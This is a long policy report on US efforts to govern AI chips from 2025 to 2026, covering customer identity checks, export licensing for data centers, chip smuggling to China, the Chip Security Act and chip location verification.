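The i2Coalition called BIS's cost analysis flawed, and at least one figure is wrong. BIS assumed that two employees would each spend 10 hours on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000, but BIS put the government's cost at $409,200. More importantly, its estimate for companies covered only administrative work and left out any customers they might lose. BIS also said it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits, so nobody could tell from its analysis whether the rule was worth the money.

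### What banks' experience suggests

Officials cited banking as a model, in particular the reports that American banks must file on suspicious transactions. ITIF replied that banks see the transactions they report on, while cloud companies generally do not see their customers' content. Banks also have international standards for checking identities, which the cloud industry lacks.

Even with these advantages, banks' checks seem to catch little. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze about 0.2 percent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 American banks for a 2018 study and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of their suspicious activity reports. The checks may still be useful, since these figures leave out criminals who were deterred, and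 investigators may use a report without contacting the bank again.

*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2012) provides more direct evidence on ownership checks. The researchers posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International standards require such firms to identify the real owners. In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Someone who wanted an anonymous company through which to rent chips would probably have had little trouble getting one.

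Identity checks exclude honest people. In the World Bank's 2017 Global Findex survey, roughly a fifth of adults without a bank account gave a lack of documents as one reason. Banks also drop whole groups of customers whose risks cost too much to assess. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which many Somali families relied on for money from relatives abroad.

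Cloud companies facing prison terms for violations might be similarly cautious about a small laboratory in a poor country, or a start-up whose owners are hard to trace, because such customers bring in little revenue and need a lot of checking. Today those who are refused can try another provider or buy their own chips. People without bank accounts can use cash, but under confinement a researcher turned down by every licensed data center would have no legal substitute. The 2024 proposal required procedures for legitimate customers who failed verification, but a confinement law would need something stronger, such as a right of appeal to someone other than the provider.

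### A rule that never took effect

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reseller checks and the reports on AI training. The 2021 order did not depend on it, so the Commerce Department could still have gone ahead with the identity checks on providers' direct customers, but it does not seem to have done so. In 2026 AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as proposed. As of December 2026 American cloud companies apparently have no general duty to verify their customers' identities, although a BIS rule of November 2026 requires licenses for some data centers that rent computing to Chinese companies.

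California came closer to a rule that covered residents. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, in August 2024. The bill applied to operators of clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million, the operator had to:

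- obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's training runs and models promptly.

This was close to what Egan and Heim had recommended, and the high threshold would have spared almost every university and start-up. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, the next major AI safety bill to become law in the state, in 2025, left out the customer checks.

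### Asking Chinese buyers to screen their users

The United States has one customer-screening condition in force, but it applies to chips sold to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in effect since January 15, 2026, lets officials consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, the exporter must submit a description of the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures, which have to prevent military, intelligence and weapons-related users and blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

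If the buyer rents out the chips, BIS also bars anyone from passing on the weights of a model trained on them to a user not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would prevent a Chinese developer that trained an open-weight model on rented H200s from publishing it without American permission. BIS does not explain how it would enforce this condition.

The screening is also hard to verify. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance, but no independent auditor has to check whether the buyer screens its customers. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the exporter's certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It would mostly be checking an American company's account of what a Chinese company had promised. A Chinese cloud company might also find it difficult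 to refuse its own government. In the 1990s, Silicon Graphics relied on a buyer's description of its own work, and the computers it sold ended up in a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

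## American export rules on who may run and rent AI chips, 2025 to 2026

The screening conditions on H200 sales cover a few products and one destination. A year before writing them, BIS tried to license large AI data centers in most of the world. That attempt failed, and a second one in March 2026 remained a draft. A narrower rule took effect in November 2026 and depends on both who rents the chips and where they are.

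### Ceilings, exceptions and approved operators

The Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, a week before leaving office. Under this AI Diffusion Rule, exporters could ship AI chips freely to 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan. BIS would keep refusing nearly all sales to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Each of the roughly 120 other countries, including Mexico, Portugal, Israel and Switzerland, got a ceiling on chip imports. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS would normally approve licenses until a country reached its ceiling and refuse them afterwards.

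The rule stated its limits in TPP. Dividing them by the H100's 15,832 gives the same numbers of chips that The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Biden administration proposes new rules on exporting AI chips* reported:

| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country ceiling | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country ceiling after an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
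| Operator approved for one country, after two years | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s needed no license and did not count towards a country's ceiling of 50,000. Running at half their top speed, 1,700 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's treaty, in a week, and 50,000 could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days. So the ceilings would have limited how many large projects a country could host, but would not have ruled out any single one.

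Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become approved operators, which BIS called validated end users. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes two kinds. A company based in the United States or an allied country could get "universal" status, a single authorization to build data centers anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries. Companies from most other countries could get "national" status, which covered specified locations. Either kind of operator's chips did not count against the host country's ceiling, according to BIS guidance.

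Universal operators had no overall cap, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries. They could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with 1 million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 outside the allied group, with at most 70,000 in any one country, such as Malaysia.

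According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the rule already required buyers of certain shipments to promise not to provide computing power to anyone outside the allied group, even by renting it out over the internet. Above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive that promise before the first export. The rule also restricted exports of model weights if training had used at least 10²⁶ FLOP, but it exempted open-weight models.

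### Why the rule favored large cloud companies

The Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis write that the rule sought to route most purchases through a handful of American cloud companies. A Portuguese cloud company without approved status would have competed with every other large Portuguese buyer for 50,000 chips, while an approved American company could have built a data center in Portugal without its chips counting toward that limit. By Epoch AI's count, Google's custom chips alone were equivalent to almost 4 million H100s. Seven percent of that is about 280,000, more than five times what the rule allowed for all of Portugal's unapproved buyers together. The Portuguese company could have applied to Washington for national status, but it would have had to accept American security conditions.

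The reactions fit this reading. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was confident the company could comply fully. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members sell the chips, warned that the United States was "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". Nvidia complained that the rule covered technology already found in gaming PCs. Shares in GDS Holdings, a Chinese data center developer, fell more than 18 percent in a day.

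Officials had reason to prefer big operators. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, wanted the most advanced AI work to stay in the United States and close allies, and a few large companies are easier to supervise. Universities and hospitals would mostly have qualified for the small-order exception. The rules would mainly have burdened mid-sized cloud companies outside the allied group and governments that wanted a national AI industry without renting computing power from American companies.

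Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month BIS announced it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to the new administration, amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Since BIS never applied the ceilings, nobody knows how many chips they would have kept from China or how much business they would have moved to American companies.

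### The worldwide licensing draft of March 2026

The first serious attempt at a replacement would have covered allies as well. On March 5, 2026, Alper and Nellis reported on a draft under which an exporter could need a license for even a small shipment to almost any country. The conditions grew with the size of the installation:

- **Fewer than 1,000 chips.** The exporter could avoid a license by monitoring the chips, if the buyer ran software that prevented anyone from linking them to others in a cluster.
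- **Up to 100,000 chips.** The buyer's government would have to give assurances to Washington.
- **Up to 200,000 chips.** American export officials might also visit the site.
- **200,000 chips or more.** The foreign country might have to invest in American AI data centers or provide security guarantees.

Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) gives the unit as Nvidia's GB300, which is equivalent to about two and a half H100s. The smallest category would therefore have gone up to roughly 2,500 H100s. That category's software condition is relevant to confinement because one of the main worries about small clusters is that someone will combine them. Software that reliably prevented this would weaken the case for moving such clusters, though an owner with physical access to the machines might find a way to remove it.

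Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the draft could reduce the diversion of chips to China. But he thought it covered far too many countries, and suspected that the administration wanted leverage in negotiations with allies. The investment condition supports that suspicion, since investing in American data centers does not make foreign ones more secure. China's Fudan University objected that letting American officials inspect servers and learn who rented them would turn foreign data centers into something like American "enclaves", a concern Europeans might share. India had accepted similar terms for one Cray supercomputer in the 1980s, but the draft would have applied them to large installations around the world.

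A White House official soon told Axios that the draft did not reflect what President Trump had said about export controls. On March 13, eight days after the press reports, the government's website listed the draft as withdrawn, without giving a reason. Three days later the Commerce Department opened the next phase of a program to promote exports of complete American AI systems.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

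Smugglers had meanwhile been bringing restricted chips into China for developers there, which broke American law. Chinese companies had also been renting such chips in other countries, which the export rules did not clearly forbid. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes an early case in which the Chinese company iFlytek used Nvidia's A100 chips, the predecessor of the H100, through cloud services. By 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology called remote access a path of least resistance for buyers shut out by the controls.

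In the best-known case, Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, provides computing to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of also sending some of its Nvidia chips to China. According to a Bloomberg analysis of customs records, relayed by the blogger Dubitsky (2026) in *Nvidia*, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary received at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 processors. Other reports put the company's Nvidia deals at up to $12 billion. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese customers used them over the internet, most of this trade may have been legal.

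Enforcement was slow. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. By November 2026 the Justice Department was running a criminal investigation, and Singapore had confirmed its own investigation into possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia. Neither investigation had publicly established how many chips reached China.

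Estimates of the total vary widely. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put it at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so if all the chips were H100s, the number would be:

1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 10 × 8 = 1.2 million H100s

The true number of chips is probably lower, because newer chips draw more power. It would still be well above the roughly 240,000 smuggled processors mentioned in Newton's *Jensen wants to come back* (2026). MIRI's range from the previous year, 100,000 to 1 million H100s, includes Newton's figure but not 1.2 million.

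In December, SemiAnalysis published some of the trade data behind its view. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. The figures differ because Taiwan records where a shipment goes next, while China records where the goods were made. If a server travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan.

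That gap shows that goods reach China indirectly, but many of them are ordinary servers that anyone may sell there. Prices are better evidence of smuggling, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary office server. Nanos and colleagues value the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. However, customs records do not identify the chip inside a server, and BIS had allowed case-by-case sales of the H200 to China since January. The figures make large-scale smuggling very likely, but they do not establish its size.

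### A license for serving Chinese customers

BIS released its new rule on November 16, 2026. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia following scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, though he has since returned. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to BIS (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule took effect on November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

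Its main provision applies to data centers that serve companies based in China, Macau or any arms-embargoed country. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives such companies more than 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

If a Norwegian data center wanted to buy H100s and rent 1,000 of them to the Oslo subsidiary of a Chinese company, the supplier would need a license. This is true even though Norway is a close ally and the customer has a Norwegian address, because the rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. If the data center rented out only 700 H100s, the total would be 11.1 million TPP, and the provision would not apply.

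Splitting the chips between two buildings would not necessarily avoid the need for a license. The rule counts together the chips in "linked data centers", sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they operate as one. If the Norwegian company rented out another 100 H100s at a linked site, its total would rise to 12.7 million TPP and it would need a license. MIRI's treaty counts chips together on similar grounds, but it also sets a connection speed that an inspector can measure. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating computing for Chinese customers from the rest, and that they use the comment period to question how BIS adds up the chips.

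The obligation continues after the sale. A data center that bought its chips to serve European customers would need a license before renting Chinese tenants more than the threshold, even if it had bought the chips secondhand. The rule also covers American chips installed in foreign-made servers. Data centers must check who owns and controls their customers, a task at which banks and company registrars have a poor record. Chinese online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems, a large use that the rule exempts.

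The threshold is high enough to allow useful amounts of computing. At half their top speed, 758 H100s could do as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's training run in about 46 days, though a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than four years. On a plain reading, a Chinese developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies without any company exceeding the limit. Slow connections between the ten groups of chips would make it hard to train one large model across them, but the developer could easily use them to serve finished models or run many smaller experiments.

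Data centers that already had Chinese customers above the threshold got 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This is a strong threat to a business that needs new American chips every few years, though not to an owner planning to close. Morrison Foerster thinks the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal can be contested.

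### Five more countries

A separate provision requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS says the risk of diversion is higher than normal in these countries. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to Stan. The rule also restores older license requirements for several other groups of countries. Under it, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new export controls.

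At the same time, BIS formally deleted most of the Diffusion Rule, including the country ceilings, several license exceptions and the control on model weights. It kept an exception for making chips abroad and its worldwide authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Switzerland and Portugal are permanently free of the ceilings, but Malaysia faces a licensing requirement that may be stricter than a ceiling of 50,000.

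The exemption for American companies gives them the same advantage that critics saw in the Diffusion Rule. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data center for Malaysian hospitals must wait for the US government's permission, while an American cloud company can build one nearby without it and rent computing to the same hospitals. BIS has a plausible security reason, since American companies are easier to prosecute, but much of the burden falls on local companies that have no Chinese customers.

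Business in the region slowed within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop shipping them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told buyers in the region that existing orders would not arrive. Data center owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

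SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's findings. The delayed business could still go ahead if licensed, so the lasting loss may be much smaller. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and keep using foreign data centers to run finished models. That would only partly meet the rule's stated aim. BIS wants to hinder Chinese training altogether, but a developer with enough smuggled or domestic chips could continue at home.

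### Data centers on American soil

The November rule works by controlling shipments. BIS can attach conditions when a data center in Norway or Malaysia imports chips, but a data center in Virginia does not have to import them. Nanos and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that a Chinese company could still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. Such use would run counter to the policy's aim of keeping American computing power from Chinese developers.

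Congress has been working on a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would close this gap. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS has held for nearly twenty years that providing computing power over the internet is not an export. The bill would let BIS directly control foreigners' remote use of American goods, software and technology, wherever the machines are. The law firm Baker McKenzie quotes the bill's test as whether the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. It would give BIS the power to require a license for every foreign customer, but would not itself impose that requirement.

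Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026. The bill then went to the Senate banking committee, according to Congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators are backing a Senate version. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. Patel and colleagues expected the bill or something like it to advance after Huang's resignation, but warned that badly designed limits would hurt American interests. The Senate had not passed the bill as of early December 2026.

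### From locations to customers

When American controls on AI chips began in 2022, they focused on where a chip was going. By 2026 BIS also had to consider who would use it and who owned that user, because a developer in Beijing could use a chip in Malaysia almost as well as one in Beijing. A policy confining high-end computing to licensed data centers would therefore need rules for renters from the start.

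The November rule is less intrusive than the inspections in MIRI's treaty, because whether a license is needed depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing is involved. These criteria suit a policy aimed at companies from particular countries better than one aimed at dangerous models. The limit of 758 H100s is 47 times the treaty's threshold of 16, since BIS is trying to hold back a national industry and MIRI wants to prevent even a single prohibited run.

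The Megaspeed case is awkward evidence for supporters of confinement. The company bought billions of dollars' worth of chips from a manufacturer that knew its customer, yet officials still could not say publicly where all of them had gone. A compulsory register with inspections would make such a loss easier to notice, but chips that report their own location might do the same without being moved to licensed data centers. Neither measure would have stopped the offshore rentals, because those chips stayed where their owners said they were.

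None of these rules limits what Americans may own in the United States. A company in Ohio can buy 10,000 H100s without a BIS license, and in Southeast Asia the November rule gives American companies better terms than local ones. The Remote Access Security Act would not restrict domestic ownership either, because it covers foreign users. Export law gives BIS no authority over an ordinary sale from one American to another, so the government would need a new statute to confine chips in the United States to licensed data centers.

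## Chips that report their own location as an alternative to confinement

If a chip could report where it was and what it was doing, a regulator might let its owner keep it. A university with 24 H100s could leave them in its own machine room, and inspectors would visit only when something looked wrong. MIRI's treaty proposal argues that governments need to consolidate chips until such technology exists. Reporting a location is much easier than reporting a workload. Congress is close to requiring location checks or audits for AI chips sold abroad.

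### The Chip Security Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. That June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a revised text to the annual defense bill.

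The June text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that anyone exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to show whether someone has illegally diverted the chips to an arms-embargoed country such as China. Commerce could choose among several kinds and vary them by region and company:

- **Audits.** Someone periodically counts the chips at the approved site.
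- **Attestations.** An American company that controls the chips, or another organization that Commerce trusts, periodically certifies that none are missing.
- **Location checks.** The chip answers signals from a server in a known place.
- **Other methods.** Commerce may accept anything that gives it significant confidence.

A data center could therefore comply without any tracking software. The bill covers only products that companies design or market for data centers, which leaves out gaming graphics cards. It also exempts chips in the United States, so the company in Ohio with 10,000 H100s would have no new duties. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

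The deadlines have grown longer. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require basic mechanisms. Under the version the committee passed, stronger ones might not be required until about four years after enactment.

As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, though the final text may differ from the June version.

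The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On November 30 it announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for American government audits. Tracking seems feasible if Nvidia is about to require it of its own customers, but the company has declined to say whether it can stop smuggling.

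### How a signal measures distance

Location checks rely on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. They work like this:

1. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored in its hardware, and sends it back. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
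3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and stops the timer.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be. Other servers can repeat the measurement, and the chip must be somewhere within range of all of them.

Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second. Suppose a server in Singapore gets an answer after 4 milliseconds. The signal has to go there and back, so the distance is half of what it could cover in that time:

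200,000 km per second × 0.004 seconds ÷ 2 = 400 km

The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. Even if the signal traveled by radio at the speed of light, the chip could be at most 600 kilometers away. China's nearest province, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from a chip 3,000 kilometers away or from one across the street on a congested network. Because an owner can delay a signal but cannot speed it up, the method can confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but cannot by itself show that someone has smuggled it. Inspectors might still need to visit a compliant data center that has a poor connection.

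Supporters disagree about how precisely a chip can be located. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, gives a figure of about 50 miles, or 80 kilometers. In TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, the former engineer Tim Fist claims only that the right country can be identified. Fist's estimate seems safer for a worldwide system, because a round trip over 80 kilometers of fiber takes 0.8 milliseconds, which leaves little time for network equipment or for the chip to sign its answer. Knowing the country is enough in Malaysia, but establishing it could be difficult near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometers from China, so a server there would need the chip's answer within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a move across the border.

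*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier study by two MIRI researchers, identifies the private key as the main weakness. Someone who extracted the key could load it onto an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer promptly while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. Ansari considers large-scale spoofing a theoretical concern so far and rates software location checks as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says prototypes already run on H100s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, but it has no reason to falsify their locations.

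### What a location cannot show

A location check does not show what a chip is computing or for whom. A chip in Kuala Lumpur reports the same location whether it is processing hospital scans or training a model for a company in Beijing.

Location checks are also too imprecise to enforce the treaty's limit of 16 H100s in one place. A check with a 50-mile error could not distinguish 40 H100s spread over ten Boston offices from 40 in one basement. A register of owners would help, but not if the owners were secretly working together. Location checks can therefore replace confinement if the aim is to keep chips out of certain countries, but preventing certain kinds of training requires monitoring what the chips compute.

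### Chips that report their work or need permission

A regulator could monitor what a chip computes through a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The H100 has one, and in principle it could send the regulator signed proof that a training run had stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP without revealing the code or data. Ansari found in April 2026 that the existing version did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, while a large training run uses hundreds or thousands. Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would support such jobs. The environment may also be insecure, because researchers have repeatedly broken the sealed areas in Intel's processors.

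Other designs would make the chip depend on permission. In one that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits each hold an allowance of computing that shrinks with use. When the allowance runs out, the circuit disables its part of the chip until a regulator sends a new signed license. The circuits would take up very little of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

10,000 circuits × 40,000 transistors = 400 million, or 0.5 percent

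A less severe version would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that stay locked until the customer pays for them, but it is much harder to make a lock that can withstand a government with a laboratory and physical possession of the chip.

A connection limit built into the chip would serve the same purpose as the anti-clustering software in the March 2026 export draft. The chip could exchange data quickly with a fixed group of other chips and only slowly with any others. But start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and nobody has worked out how slow the links would have to be to prevent large training runs without hindering legitimate science.

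Ansari's ratings show how far most of these ideas are from use:

| Method | What a regulator could learn or control | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Number and place of chips | Usable now |
| Location check in software | Rough location | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | Amount of computing | Needs research and development |
| Proof of workload | Properties of a job | Needs research and development |
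| Periodic license or off-switch | Whether the chip runs | Needs research and development |
| Limits on links built into chips | Size of a cluster | Speculative |
| Joint approval by several governments | Whether a training run starts | Speculative |

Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a secure processor added next to an existing chip to check its work. In November 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test a version in under two years and then fit it to chips already in use. Ansari still classed such devices as research in 2026. AI may shorten the design work, but manufacturers would still have to produce the hardware, and owners would have to replace or modify millions of chips. Scher and Thiergart also recommended starting early on centralizing chips, which is consistent with the treaty Scher later helped write.

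### The Clipper Chip comparison

Nvidia says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its products. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* opposes the 2025 bill on security grounds, arguing that a mechanism that reports to an outside server gives attackers another target and that banks, hospitals and armies use the same chips.

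Critics compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The chip scrambled communications but had built-in keys that let law enforcement read them. Security experts warned that criminals and spies might exploit the same access, and the government dropped the project after a fierce backlash.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks would need only a software update, could not read anyone's data, and would be controlled by companies instead of a secret government program. This is a good answer on location, because a stolen location key would let someone lie about where a chip was but could not expose a private conversation, as a stolen Clipper key could.

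The June version of the bill says that nothing in it may be "construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch. That is weaker than the group's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and the same passage preserves Commerce's other export powers. Commerce would also have to study further methods of preventing unauthorized use, and could later require enhanced mechanisms. Critics have some reason to expect pressure to do so, since Foster's original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling*.

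The Clipper comparison applies much better to chips that need periodic permission to run. Anyone who held or stole the signing keys could shut down a hospital's computers or a rival country's industry. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disabling is political, because many states would refuse to give another government that power. Splitting the keys among several governments would reduce the danger, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

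### Privacy, cost and reliability

A location check would expose much less than confinement, because owners could keep patient records and unreleased models on their own premises, without resident inspectors or cameras. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says companies would hold the location data and alert officials only to credible evidence of diversion or tampering. However, the June text would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, which could create a large government database.

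Location reporting would probably also cost much less than confinement. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need 10 more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Confinement would take 200 inspectors if there were 100 licensed data centers and each had two resident inspectors, as American nuclear plants do. Neither estimate covers all the costs. The budget office did not count what companies would spend on the mechanisms, because it does not treat conditions on an export license as a mandate.

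Confinement is more reliable. Guards and cameras can stop someone from removing a chip, whereas a chip that stops responding to a landmark server keeps computing wherever it is. The lack of a response alerts officials, but they still have to find the chip. Chips that have already been smuggled would presumably never get the update, and data centers cut off from the internet would need audits instead. Rehman objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which an owner might anticipate. An owner who had lent chips to someone else could retrieve them before the audit.

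For small clusters, location checks combined with surprise visits might be an acceptable substitute for confinement. At half their top speed, the university's 24 H100s would need about 16 months to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors who came twice a year would have at least two chances to ask about the run. But the same chips could reach the treaty's limit for improving an older model, 10²³ FLOP, in seven weeks, and a run that short could begin and end between visits.

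## What private owners could still do with the hardware they keep

A confinement rule lets private owners keep any hardware below its threshold. Under MIRI's treaty, that includes home computers, office workstations and clusters of up to 16 H100s. The rule works only if this hardware stays harmless, which depends on what existing models people can run on it and what new ones they can train.

### What fits on a card, a desktop machine and a server

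Memory usually determines which models a computer can run. The chip has to hold the model's weights, a record of the text it is working on and some supporting software. Epoch AI estimates that weights compressed to 4 bits take 0.54 bytes per parameter, as engineers call each number in the weights. A conversation of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) takes 6.6 gibibytes, and the software takes 2. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 29.8 gibibytes, which leaves 21.2 for the weights. One gibibyte is 1.074 billion bytes, so:

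21.2 × 1.074 billion ÷ 0.54 ≈ 42 billion parameters

Epoch AI rounds this down to 40 billion. The older RTX 4090 has room for about 27 billion.

By the spring of 2026, models of that size could program well. The website Intelligibberish (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B as running on an RTX 4090 at 30 to 40 tokens per second, faster than most people read, and scoring 77.2 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of real software repairs. A related model uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so it runs about three times as fast, and it scores 73.4 percent. These scores may not reflect the accuracy a model can lose when it is compressed to fit on a card.

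Desktop AI machines trade speed for memory. Nvidia's DGX Spark has 128 gigabytes, which by the same formula is enough for roughly 200 billion parameters, though a model that used all of them for every token would generate text slowly.

The largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, could run the best open-weight models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of these models at around 1 terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold them, while eight have only 640.

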